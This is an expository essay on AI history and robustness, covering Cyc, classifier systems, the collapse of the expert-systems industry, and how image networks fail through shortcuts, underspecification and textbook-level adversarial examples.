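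Cyc was supposed to cure brittleness by working out the "unless" clauses of a rule itself. Lenat's example was a medical rule about a patient who answers yes to "do you have X?" Asking a patient a question is a kind of communication, and Cyc's frame for communication requires that the listener understand and that the speaker want to convey the message. Its frame for remembering requires the memory to be accurate. Cyc could reverse these conditions to get a list of exceptions without help from a medical expert: the patient may have misunderstood the question, not wanted to tell the truth, or remembered wrongly.

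The same knowledge was meant to ease the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. The plan was to carefully encode about 400 very different articles, then have 10 to 50 people add some 30,000 more by copying the closest existing entry and changing what differed. An entry on Britannia metal, for instance, could start as a copy of the one on pewter. Cyc would also suggest analogies. If it contained the analogy between treating a disease and fighting a war, and a rule about sending infiltrators to undermine an enemy, it could suggest a medical version of that rule. Lenat and colleagues recognised that some analogies, such as treating nuclear weapons like conventional ones, can be useful in one situation and fatally misleading in a nearly identical one.

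By the mid-1990s the team had entered about a million statements by hand. Lenat (1995) gives some examples: people have to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table isn't a table.

### What Cyc cost and what came of it

In 1987, Lenat and Feigenbaum predicted that a knowledge base of under a million frames would bring a significant improvement. They estimated that building it would take about 200 person-years, $50 million and a decade. One argument for the size was that a person who stores four memories an hour from birth to age 21 ends up with roughly 800,000. Once the system, Cyc, reached that size, they expected it to learn mostly by reading, and eventually by doing its own research.

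Published figures for the resources Cyc used differ widely. Communications of the ACM reports that Lenat got 400 researchers and more than $500 million from MCC, starting in 1983. Those figures can't be right for Cyc alone. Lenat put the total effort from 1984 to 1995 at one person-century, or an average of about nine people at a time. Four hundred researchers would have done that much work in three months. The larger figures most likely describe the whole consortium, which had many other projects.

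*Obituary for Cyc* (Liu, 2025) gives totals of $200 million, 2,000 person-years and about 30 million statements for the project's full forty years. That is four times the money and ten times the labour forecast in 1987. If Lenat's figure for 1995 is also correct, about 95 percent of the work came after that year, when Cyc was supposed to be doing most of its own learning.

Cyc moved to a private company in 1994 and found some customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a system that let doctors search for patients by typing requests in English, and another that looked for insider trading. The second flagged a possible case after finding in an organizational chart that two people had once sat next to each other. Cyc's knowledge base included the fact that people who sit next to each other know each other, the kind of fact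 Lenat had set out to collect.

These uses suggest that broad knowledge can help with particular tasks, but they fall far short of what Lenat had promised. Liu argues that there is still no evidence that Cyc has general intelligence, a problem made worse by the company's secrecy. Communications of the ACM attributes the disappointment partly to the fact that no one can build a single consistent knowledge base. Lenat and Feigenbaum had anticipated that difficulty and required only that each region of the knowledge base be internally consistent, so inconsistency is unlikely to be the full explanation. A simpler explanation is that machine learning never took over the work of entering knowledge, and people had to keep doing it by hand.

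### Rules that compete and evolve

John Holland, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, wanted to remove the need to write rules by hand. From the mid-1970s he developed classifier systems, in which a program generates its own rules, tests them and replaces the ones that do badly. In *Escaping Brittleness* (1986) he proposed classifier systems as a remedy for the brittleness of expert systems.

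A classifier system receives its information as strings of ones and zeros. A small robot, for example, might receive four-digit messages that record whether an object is ahead, moving, large and near. The message 1001 means that a small, stationary object is ahead and near. Each rule, or classifier, has a condition of the same length, in which the symbol # matches either digit, so the condition 1##1 matches any object that is ahead and near. A rule with this condition might turn the robot away, while a more specific rule, with the condition 1001, might drive it straight over the object.

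Both rules match the message 1001, so they compete. Every rule has a strength, which reflects how well it has done so far, and makes a bid:

bid = 0.1 × specificity × strength

A rule's specificity is the share of digits in its condition that are not #. The general rule has a specificity of 0.5 and, if its strength is 100, bids 5. The specific rule has a specificity of 1 and, if its strength is 80, bids 8. In the simplest version, the highest bid wins, so the robot drives over the object.

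The winning rule loses strength equal to its bid and gains a reward if the action turns out well. If the robot gets stuck, the specific rule gets no reward and its strength drops from 80 to 72. After five such failures its strength is about 47 and its bid is only 4.7, so the general rule wins and the robot turns away. XCON's engine also favoured special cases, but a bad one kept winning until an engineer found it.

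Many tasks require several steps before any reward arrives. Holland's solution let rules post messages that other rules could match. A winning rule pays its bid to the rules whose messages it used, and those rules pay the ones before them. Over many repetitions, part of the reward reaches the rules behind the early steps that made success possible. Holland called this the bucket brigade, after a line of people passing buckets of water to a fire.

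New rules come from a genetic algorithm, a procedure modelled on natural selection. It picks strong rules as parents and swaps parts of them. For example, cutting 1##1 and 10#0 in the middle and swapping their second halves gives 1##0 and 10#1. The algorithm also occasionally changes a digit at random. The new rules replace weak ones. In unfamiliar situations, the system can fall back on general rules while it tries out more specific ones.

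Holland and three colleagues wrote in a book of the same year that these mechanisms allowed learning "without the 'brittleness' characteristic of most expert systems", a passage that Bull and Kovacs quote at the start of *Foundations of Learning Classifier Systems*. The results were more modest when Frey and Slate tested classifiers similar to Holland's on 20,000 patterns representing the 26 letters of the alphabet. The best version identified a little over 80 percent correctly, far better than guessing but not good enough to read a page of text. Because the test patterns came from the same collection as the training patterns, the experiment could not show whether the rules would work on a different kind of lettering.

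A weakness of Holland's original design was that a very general rule could earn large rewards in some situations and keep its strength despite doing badly in others. In 1995 Stewart Wilson introduced a version called XCS, which favours rules that accurately predict their reward, even if the reward is small. XCS became the basis for much of the later research. Classifier systems have been used successfully for data mining and other practical problems, but they remained a specialised technique and never took over a job like XCON's.

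## Why the expert systems industry collapsed

While Lenat and Holland were trying to fix brittleness, others were selling expert systems as they were. Sales reached $74 million in 1985, according to *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999), an MIT thesis on the AI companies of the period. In 1986, forecasts for the whole AI market in 1990 ranged from $2 billion to $12 billion, but the actual figure was about $400 million. By then, some of the best-known companies had failed or were shrinking.

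At least some expert systems were brittle, lacked common sense and cost a lot to keep up to date. AI researchers often blame the industry's collapse on these flaws, but the existence of the flaws doesn't prove that they caused it.

### Government money and the fear of Japan

In the early 1980s, Japan's government launched the Fifth Generation project, which aimed to make AI a reality by 1992. It planned to build computers that people could talk to in ordinary language. Feigenbaum campaigned in the United States for a response on the scale of "a kind of space shuttle program", warning that Japan would otherwise overtake America in computing as it had in televisions and motorcycles. He was a co-founder of three AI companies, so he stood to gain from the spending he called for.

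The campaign won government funding. In 1983, the American military's research agency, DARPA, began its Strategic Computing Initiative and spent about $1 billion on it over ten years. Britain and the European Community started programmes of their own. DARPA promised Congress military applications, with a self-driving land vehicle as one test case. The historian Thomas Haigh, writing in Communications of the ACM, notes that the plan assumed existing methods for expert systems, language and vision would be ready for large-scale use once computers improved. But a faster computer would not have improved MYCIN's bad advice for McCarthy's cholera patient.

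Private money followed, and one founder, Peter Hart, remembered new expert system companies appearing at about one a week. In the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018), the transcript of a meeting of expert system pioneers, Fritz Kunze, who sold AI programming software, recalls that DARPA told some of the early customers, large defence contractors, that they had to buy specialised AI workstations.

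### The 1984 panel

Drew McDermott opened a panel at the 1984 conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence by describing his AI winter scenario. The other panelists disagreed about whether disappointed customers would turn against the field (McDermott et al.).

Roger Schank of Yale thought the general public's opinion was irrelevant, but he worried about big business. Schlumberger, Xerox, Texas Instruments and others had all set up AI groups, but there weren't enough trained people to staff them, and many members had only read a book about AI. Schank expected these groups to produce less than their companies hoped, and the companies' presidents to complain to people at the level of the Secretary of Defense. He also described a property developer who wanted to build an industrial park just for expert system companies. The developer believed an expert system contained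 everything a person knew, and kept insisting on this after Schank said nobody knew how to do that yet.

John McDermott, who had created XCON, was less worried. He expected customers whose systems made mistakes to become better informed rather than give up on AI. When someone in the audience asked for examples of successful expert systems other than his own, he named several but said he did not know how their owners used them or how much money the systems saved. He could say more about a few newer systems at Digital. McDermott was one of the field's most successful builders, so his answer suggests that there was little evidence behind the boom.

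Ron Ohlander of DARPA correctly predicted a shakeout among both the computer makers and the expert system companies, but he was too optimistic in expecting the government to sustain its funding and probably increase it. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University came closest to describing what survived. He suggested that useful products would be about 10 percent AI and 90 percent other things, and that this kind of work might eventually split off from AI.

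### The fall of the Lisp machine

Most American AI researchers wrote their programs in Lisp, a language that attaches a tag to each piece of data to show its type. The tags make programs quick to try out and change, but slow to run on ordinary computers. In the 1970s, researchers at MIT built a computer designed to run Lisp efficiently. Two companies, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., formed in 1980 to sell such computers, at first for about $100,000 or more each. Texas Instruments and Xerox soon entered the market. Phillips puts the 1986 market at $200 million and Symbolics' share at 58 percent.

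Lisp machines could keep their speed advantage only if they improved as fast as ordinary processors, whose speed was doubling roughly every 18 months. At that rate, an ordinary processor that ran Lisp at one-eighth the speed of a specialised one would catch up after three doublings, or four and a half years, if the specialised one did not improve. Symbolics brought out better machines, but the makers of ordinary processors had far more money for development. Sun's general-purpose workstations could run Lisp software and cost about half as much. Tom Knight, one of the MIT designers, still considered the Symbolics machine much more productive to work on. Its price nevertheless fell from $140,000 to $40,000 in six years, and by 1987 it was becoming clear that everyone who wanted one already had one.

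Lisp Machines Inc. had raised $40 million from investors but had sales of only $10 million in 1984. It filed for bankruptcy in April 1987. Xerox closed its Lisp business in 1989, and Texas Instruments ended its Lisp line in 1991. Symbolics, which had signed ten-year leases on offices it turned out not to need, filed for bankruptcy in January 1993.

Brittleness explains very little of this. An expert system that runs on both kinds of computer gives the same answers on each, so even customers delighted with their programs would have had a reason to switch to the cheaper machine. The quality of the programs may have mattered a little. Phillips reports that hype led many people to buy Symbolics machines without knowing what to do with them, and such customers were unlikely to buy a second one.

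### DARPA and Japan lose interest

DARPA's speech recognition work went well, but other parts of the Strategic Computing Initiative disappointed, and the Reagan administration was cutting budgets. At the end of 1987, the agency abandoned its autonomous land vehicle, much as in Drew McDermott's scenario. According to a history of the programme that Haigh quotes, DARPA's leaders then chose "simply to sweep Strategic Computing under the carpet" and turned to high-performance computing for numerical problems.

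Companies that depended on military customers suffered badly. The Carnegie Group, an expert system company that John McDermott had helped found, lost its defence business in 1992. That business had brought in 40 percent of its revenue, and the company laid off a fifth of its staff.

Not everyone in the military was disappointed. At the Computer History Museum meeting, Brian McCune, who had built AI systems for the armed forces, recalled a 1989 discussion about ending all of DARPA's AI funding. Defenders of the funding said a single logistics program had saved enough to pay for 25 years of AI research, and the funding continued. The figure is second-hand and was recalled almost thirty years later, but it suggests that officials were not simply reacting to a failed technology.

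The Fifth Generation project ended in 1992, having cost the Japanese government more than $400 million and missed many of its goals. Authors cited by Phillips blamed excessive expectations, the difficulty of setting up a new kind of research institute in Japan, and a lack of enthusiasm among researchers. At the museum's meeting, Feigenbaum described the project as an excuse DARPA had used to get money for a long-standing AI programme, and he rejected the idea that American funding dried up because Japan no longer seemed threatening.

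### A market that was still growing in 1989

Companies that sold expert system software outlasted the Lisp machine makers. Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990), an issue of a trade newsletter, estimates that American vendors of tools for building expert systems took in $87.8 million in 1988 and $104.7 million in 1989, a rise of 19 percent. Income from tools that ran on mainframes, the large central computers where many companies kept their data, doubled from $11 million to $22 million. Several hundred medium-sized and large expert systems and several thousand small ones were in use.

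The newsletter's editor, Paul Harmon, called the method "less than scientific" because it relied on what vendors and customers were willing to tell him. But he still wrote that "the AI winter is over", that the weaker vendors were dead or dying, and that 1991 and 1992 would be better still. He thought two companies, Aion and AICorp, were in the best position.

In June 1992, Aion and AICorp agreed to merge. Harmon said at the museum's 2018 meeting that demand for large expert systems had never developed.

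The decline came in two stages. The Lisp machine makers and several software vendors got into trouble from about 1987. The rest of the software market declined in the early 1990s, when there was also a recession. The second stage is the better test of whether brittleness drove customers away, because by then many had used expert systems for years.

### The AI winter of the 1970s

Haigh argues that the slump after the expert systems boom was the first real AI winter, and that it lasted two decades. In Google's collection of English texts, references to artificial intelligence were less than a third as common in 2010 as at their peak in the 1980s. No AI researcher won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, between 1995 and 2010. In South Korea, however, AI publications and funding rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

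Like many others, Senator also counts an AI winter in the 1970s. Haigh thinks it never happened, because the AI research community grew steadily throughout the decade. Seven AI textbooks came out between 1971 and 1977, and by 1978 a committee of the main American computing society was recommending an elective course on AI for computer science students. However, Phillips reports that a critical review in 1973 led the British government to cut its support for AI, and that DARPA's funding began to decline in the late 1970s.

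These facts are compatible, since two important funders can cut back while a field keeps growing. But if an AI winter requires a sharp fall in both funding and interest, the 1970s don't clearly qualify. This weakens the idea that AI booms regularly end in winters, because without the 1970s the evidence for it is mostly the collapse of expert systems.

### Gill's survey of abandoned systems

*Early Expert-Systems* (Gill, 1995) provides the best evidence on why customers gave up on expert systems. Gill started with a 1987 catalogue of the first wave of commercial systems, all built in the early and mid-1980s. He located an important subset of them through a telephone survey, gathered detailed information on what had become of each one, and analysed the answers statistically and qualitatively.

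Most of the systems fell into disuse or were abandoned between 1987 and 1992, while about a third continued to thrive. Gill concluded that the short lives of many systems were not due to a failure to meet technical or economic objectives. The most significant factors appeared to be managerial:

- users did not accept the system
- the company could not keep the people who had developed it
- the system ran into trouble when it passed from development to maintenance
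- the company's priorities changed

This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the brittleness explanation, that customers switched off their expert systems because the systems gave bad answers. It is also more systematic than the memories of people who ran the companies.

The survey drew on a catalogue of commercial applications, which listed only systems that were finished or at least promising enough to publicise. It would therefore have missed projects that failed earlier because the builders could not capture the expertise. The people who answered the telephone may have preferred to blame a reorganisation rather than a program they had worked on. The survival rate of one-third is also hard to interpret without knowing how many ordinary business programs of the same age were still in use.

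*Exploring the factors associated with expert systems success* (Yoon, Guimaraes and O'Neal, 1995), in the same issue of the journal, also emphasised how people managed the systems. Its advice included shaping users' expectations, choosing experts more carefully and understanding how a system would affect users' jobs.

### What the founders blamed

Haigh's explanation fits Gill's results well. Companies bought software to automate expertise and then found they had to hire new experts to maintain it. Digital could afford its 59 maintainers, but few other companies could, especially since a shortage of AI specialists had pushed up wages.

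Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store a company's records in linked tables. Both began as bold academic ideas and reached the market through startups with close ties to universities, yet databases made Oracle one of the world's most successful businesses. It is therefore hard to blame the expert system companies' troubles only on inexperienced professors, although Phillips and some of the founders thought management was a serious problem. One of Feigenbaum's companies, IntelliCorp, went through five chief executives in a few years.

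At the Computer History Museum meeting, Brad Allen of Inference, another leading vendor, said that his company was making a million dollars a month almost as soon as it began shipping its product. He called this an illusion, because the buyers were all early adopters and government money was behind much of the interest. After trying the software, these customers decided that it was too expensive or that they could do the work themselves.

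Selling to anyone else was much harder. Feigenbaum tried to move IntelliCorp's software from Shell's research group to the department that ran Shell's main computers. The manager there had struggled to get permission to install even one new piece of software, and thought adding Lisp was crazy. Lenat remembered customers turning off most of the advanced features of Inference's product because they didn't understand them.

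The software could be valuable when skilled people built the application. Denny Brown of Teknowledge described a system for detecting fraud and mismanagement at General Motors dealerships. Shortly before a trial version was ready, one dealership went bankrupt at a cost of $8 million. The developers ran the program on the dealership's old accounts and found that it would have detected the problem about a year before the bankruptcy. But Brown added that building such systems took people with master's degrees in AI from Stanford. A vendor's revenue could therefore grow only as fast as it could hire them, whereas a database vendor could produce another copy of its program for almost nothing.

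Nobody at the session on the industry's decline said that customers left because the programs gave wrong answers in unfamiliar situations. The founders had spent their careers on the technology and may have been reluctant to blame it, though they readily criticised its complexity and their own judgement.

### How brittleness could have acted indirectly

XCON performed well partly because Digital kept paying people to add rules for new products before missing rules caused too much trouble. The program's brittleness therefore made it expensive to maintain. Feigenbaum put the maintenance cost at $2.7 million a year in 1987, about 11% of the estimated $25 million a year in savings. Maintenance costs depend largely on how often the products change, while savings depend on how many orders the program handles. A manufacturer whose products changed as often as Digital's but whose savings were a tenth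 as large would have lost money on the system.

Gill's findings suggest that losing its developers could be enough to make an expert system fail, and that money was usually not the problem. When the people who understood the rules left, nobody could safely change them, and the system gradually stopped matching the business. A manager would probably record this as a staffing problem, but a program that handled change better would have lasted longer without them.

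Lost trust is another possible cause, but the evidence for it is weaker. Gill found that users often did not accept the systems, but that broad category could include users who feared for their jobs or found the program inconvenient, as well as those who stopped relying on it after seeing it fail on an unusual case.

The strongest indirect link is to the size of the market. In notes that the moderator read out at the museum's meeting, Feigenbaum said that a broad system is not powerful enough and a narrow one has too few users. A database can store records for a bank or a shipyard without any knowledge of banking or ships, but an expert system for configuring VAX computers is useless to both. Its inference engine would work anywhere, but the customer would have to supply the knowledge, which was the hard part. In 1987, Feigenbaum asked the president of Fujitsu Laboratories what message to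 take back to America about expert systems, and the president replied, "Tell them it's too hard to get the knowledge."

This narrowness and brittleness both come from a program having no knowledge beyond its specialty. If Cyc had worked as Lenat hoped, it might have made expert systems more robust and easier to sell.

Brittleness alone can't explain the timing of the collapse. Expert systems were just as brittle in 1983, when they were attracting heavy investment, as they were in 1990. Between those years, ordinary computers became cheaper, the government became less willing to fund expert systems, and customers learned how much work the systems required. Brittleness probably added to that work and helped keep the market small, but there is little evidence that it directly drove most customers away.

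### Rule engines under other names

Many of the companies survived by changing what they sold. Phillips lists the fates of 13 AI companies from the period and reports that only three went bankrupt, including the two Lisp machine makers. Most of the others still existed in some form in 1999, sometimes as part of a larger company. Several had stopped selling general tools and specialized in an area such as customer service.

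Some newer companies did better by building the knowledge into their products from the start. Former Stanford students founded Trilogy in 1990 and sold a program like XCON, written in a mainstream programming language instead of Lisp, that sales departments could use to configure their own products. Another company, i2, used AI techniques to plan manufacturing and had revenues of $362 million in 1998. Without adjusting for inflation, that is more than three times Harmon's estimate of the combined revenues of all American expert system tool vendors in 1989.

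Other vendors turned to what the software industry calls business rules. A bank or government agency already has manuals of procedures, such as when to approve a loan, and staff turn these into rules for an inference engine. Harmon recalled at the Computer History Museum meeting that most of the vendors in this market were old expert system companies, and that the bank Wells Fargo had about 300 people working on its rules.

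Business rules avoid much of the knowledge acquisition bottleneck, because someone has already written the knowledge down. They also suit the closed world that MYCIN's builders recommended, since the organisation decides which cases its procedures cover. An unusual loan application can still cause trouble, but the bank can send it to a person.

Large software companies also adopted the technique themselves. Feigenbaum remembered giving a day-long tutorial in the mid-1980s that some Oracle employees attended. By the afternoon coffee break, they had concluded that they could put rules inside Oracle's own product and didn't need the expert system companies.

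The name "expert system" faded as the technique spread. Feigenbaum's own laboratory switched to "knowledge-based systems", and people in the industry joked that once a program worked, nobody called it AI any more. Reid Smith, who had spent 30 years on the committee of a conference on practical uses of AI, said in another session of the Computer History Museum meeting that authors now wrote less about expert systems because everybody used them, just as they didn't mention that they had written a program in Fortran.

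## Why neural networks that passed their tests failed on altered inputs

Deep learning had its first big successes with tasks that nobody has written procedures for, such as recognising a leopard in a photograph. In 2012, a network called AlexNet won an annual image recognition contest by a wide margin. The contest used ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. AlexNet was a convolutional neural network (CNN), a type that scans an image for small patterns and combines them into larger ones.

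Within a few years, CNNs matched people's scores on the ImageNet test. But researchers found that these networks could fail on slightly altered pictures that people still recognised easily.

### What a test score guarantees

The average error that training tries to reduce can be written as:

average error = (1/n) Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here n is the number of examples, f(xᵢ) is the network's answer for example i, yᵢ is the right answer, and L is a penalty for the difference between the two answers. Rare cases hardly affect an average. If one photograph in 10,000 shows a cow on a beach, a network that gets every such photograph wrong loses only 0.01 percentage points of accuracy.

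The usual guarantee that a low average error will carry over to new cases holds only if those cases come from the same distribution as the training data, as Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues note in *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010).

In a hypothetical set of photographs, half show cows and half show camels, with 95 percent of the cows on grass and 95 percent of the camels on sand. A model that uses only the background, answering "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand, is right 95 percent of the time. It also scores 95 percent on photographs held back for testing, because they have the same mix of backgrounds. On photographs with 95 percent of the cows on sand and 95 percent of the camels on grass, the model scores 5 percent, well below the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

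Ben-David and colleagues proved a limit on how large the error can be after a shift. One of their examples is a spam filter that learned from one group's email and now has to sort a new user's. In simplified form, the limit is:

E(new) ≤ E(old) + ½d + λ

E(old) and E(new) are the model's error rates on the old and new kinds of data. The term ½d measures how much the two kinds differ for models of this type. Two such models may disagree on different shares of the old and new data, and ½d is the largest gap between those shares for any pair. The last term, λ, is the lowest total error, old plus new, that a single model of this type can achieve. If the new user and the old group disagree about what counts as spam, no filter suits them both and λ is large.

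In the cow example, suppose there are only two possible models, one that classifies by the background and one that classifies by the animal. They disagree on 5 percent of the original photographs and 95 percent of the swapped ones, so ½d is 90 percentage points. The animal model makes no errors on either set, so λ is zero. The bound for the background model is 5 + 90 + 0 = 95 percent, which equals its error rate on the swapped photographs. The bound for the animal model is 90 percent, though its actual error is zero. The bound therefore describes the worst case and doesn't predict what a particular model will do.

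Engineers can estimate d without knowing the right answers for the new data, by training another model to distinguish old emails from new ones. If that model can't tell them apart, the two kinds are similar. But λ depends on the right answers, so without some labelled examples of the new email, engineers have to assume that it is small. The theorem applies to the models of 2026 as well as those of 2010. Training on more varied data can make new cases less different from the old ones, but collecting more of the same data can't.

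### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general, like the grass behind the cows. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were at the top left or bottom right. The network could have told them apart by shape, position or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller, but it learned to use position. It did well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than chance when the researchers changed the positions.

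A network could pass the ordinary test with any of the three rules, so nobody could tell from its score which one it had learned. In the cow example, a model that relies on the animal would score five points higher than one that relies on the background, but training may still produce the second kind. Geirhos and colleagues note that common training methods favour simple functions, and that the usual penalty creates little pressure to learn more once a simple feature works.

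Their paper collects similar failures from real networks. Some failed to recognise cows on beaches, and one labelled an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. BERT, a language model that many researchers used at the time, did better than chance at choosing the right line of argument by detecting words such as "not". When researchers removed these cues from the data, its accuracy dropped to chance. Animals also take shortcuts. Experimenters discovered that rats which seemed to distinguish colours well in one maze were smelling the paint.

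Geirhos and colleagues argued that larger datasets alone would not remove shortcuts, since a million photographs of cows can have the same bias as a thousand. They recommended routine testing on data that differ systematically from the training data. In *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness*, Gupta and Passerone (2025) report that large image models trained on broad data can still be vulnerable to distribution shifts and noise.

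### Elephant skin on a cat

Shortcuts can come from the object itself as well as from its background. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested people and four CNNs on 1,280 images that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. The people and the networks sorted the images into 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose shape 95.9 percent of the time, while ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, chose it 22.1 percent of the time.

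Small details are often enough to do well on ImageNet. A network modified to use only patches nine pixels wide, with no information about how they fitted together, still had the right category among its top five guesses for 70 percent of ordinary photographs.

The researchers then redrew the ImageNet photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which made texture useless as a clue. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures chose shape 81 percent of the time and coped better with every kind of distortion they tried except blurring. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76 to 60 percent, but training on both kinds of picture and then briefly on ordinary ones raised it to just under 77 percent. The network's design therefore did not force it to rely on texture.

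Later researchers have questioned whether texture was the right explanation. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) observe that the texture in the 2018 images filled the background as well as the object, which made texture a stronger clue. People also answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time. When they smoothed away texture, a ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80 percent of its original accuracy. When they cut each image into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys the shapes of small parts, it kept 28 percent. On the shuffled images, people kept 76 percent, the same network with modern training kept 62 percent, and a newer CNN kept 65 percent.

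*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the 2018 images were hard even for people to recognise. It also criticised the scoring because it uses only the ratio of shape answers to texture answers. A network that recognises 8 percent of the shapes and 2 percent of the textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80 and 20 percent.

Researchers still disagree about how much networks rely on texture. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard networks still mostly follow texture, while networks trained with the help of language rely more on shape. But like earlier studies, it uses images with conflicting shapes and textures, so some of the same objections may apply. The evidence that older networks depended too much on small local details is stronger than the evidence that those details were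 textures. Better training has reduced this dependence but not eliminated it.

### Equally accurate networks that behave differently

The training data alone doesn't determine which shortcuts a network learns. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found that networks trained in the same way on the same data often have different weaknesses. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in the random seed, which determines random choices such as the starting weights. All 50 scored close to 75.9 percent on ordinary ImageNet photographs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7 percent with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A network's score on the ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its score on the pixelated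 ones.

The researchers call this underspecification, meaning that many different solutions do equally well on the data and the test. They illustrate it with a standard model of an epidemic, in which β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and D is how many days they stay infectious. Early on, infections grow at a daily rate of about β − 1/D, so the first weeks of data determine only that one number. A growth rate of 0.2 could mean that β is 0.3 and D is 10 (0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2), or that β is 0.7 and D is 2 (0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2). Both versions fit the early data, but about 30 percent of the population is infected at the peak in the first version, compared with less than 5 percent in the second.

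D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in networks meant for practical use. Ten networks for detecting diabetic eye disease differed more from one another on images from a new type of camera than on the standard test. Copies of BERT varied in how strongly they associated occupations with gender, and the correlation between these associations and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

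Underspecification still affects much newer models. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) compared six training runs of a speech recognition model. Their word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-back recordings from the collection used for training, but by 8.57 points between the best and the worst on a different collection. Even on ordinary test data, models with similar accuracy can disagree about individual cases. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026), such models gave conflicting predictions for up to about half of the cases.

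There is some evidence that scale helps. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-word probabilities of language models trained with different seeds. Late in training, only the larger models became more alike, but they could still all share the same shortcut.

### How tiny changes add up

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that they could change a network's answer by altering an image in deliberately chosen ways that people could not see. They called the altered images adversarial examples. An image designed to mislead one network often misled others, even those trained on different data.

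Some researchers suspected that the extreme complexity of deep networks caused these failures. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that a model that only multiplies and adds has the same weakness if its inputs contain enough numbers.

Suppose a model tells cats from dogs by multiplying each number in an image by a weight and adding up the results. A positive total means cat and a negative total means dog. A colour image 224 pixels wide and high contains about 150,000 numbers, which we can put on a scale from 0 to 1. Let the average size of the weights be 0.01, ignoring their signs. An attacker lowers every number that has a positive weight by 0.004 and raises every number that has a negative weight by 0.004. This is about the smallest step in brightness that an ordinary image file can record. Every one of these changes pushes the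 total down, and together they lower it by:

0.004 × 0.01 × 150,000 = 6

If the total was 3 (a 95 percent probability of cat), it is now −3 (a 95 percent probability of dog). Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the total by only about 0.015. A model can therefore tolerate slight graininess and still fail on an adversarial example that has no visible flaws.

Deep networks are more complicated than linear models, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same attack to work. An attacker can calculate how a small change in each pixel would alter the error, just as training does for each weight, and then shift every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error. When the researchers used this attack on a network that read handwritten digits, it misread 89.4 percent of the altered digits, with an average confidence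 of 97.6 percent. The changes were visible, but people could still read the digits.

### What defences cost

The most widely studied defence is adversarial training. At each step, developers attack the network they are training and then adjust its weights so that it gives the right answer despite the attack. Goodfellow and colleagues used this method to reduce the error rate on altered digits from 89.4 to 17.9 percent. It also slightly improved accuracy on unaltered digits, but with more varied images, adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs.

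RobustBench, a public leaderboard, measures how well such defences work. Its best-known test uses CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and lets the attacker change each colour value by up to 8/255, or about 3 percent of the full range. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared ordinary models with all 186 adversarially trained models in the RobustBench catalogue, the newest of which date from 2024.

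| Test and largest allowed change | Average accuracy on ordinary images | Average accuracy under attack | Average loss compared with an undefended network of the same or similar design |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories), 8/255 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

The most robust CIFAR-10 model classifies 93.6 percent of ordinary images correctly and 75.3 percent correctly under attack. The best undefended model classifies 99.5 percent of ordinary images correctly, so the robust model makes about 13 times as many mistakes on them, though part of that gap comes from differences in design. Newer work has not removed the trade-off between robustness and accuracy. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports better resistance to attack, again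 with a modest loss of accuracy on ordinary images.

Even 75 percent may be too optimistic, because many defences looked strong until someone designed an attack specifically for them. The test also covers only attacks that change colours by up to 3 percent, and a printed sticker on a real object can change them by more.

### Are adversarial examples a flaw?

In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued that adversarial examples exploit patterns that help predict the right answer, even though people can't see them. They altered images so that a network gave a particular wrong answer, such as "cat" for a picture of a dog, and labelled each image with that wrong answer. They then trained a new network on these images alone. The labels looked wrong to a person, but the new network still did much better than chance on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs, so the invisible changes must have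 contained real information about cats.

The linear argument explains how small changes can have a large effect, and Ilyas and colleagues explain what some of those changes consist of. Their account also helps explain why adversarial examples carry over between networks, since different networks can learn the same patterns from similar data. It suggests that defences reduce accuracy on unaltered inputs because a network that ignores fragile patterns loses some useful information. Modas (2022), in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, provides some support, finding that when attackers could alter only a few pixels, the pixels they needed to change tended to lie on meaningful features of the image.

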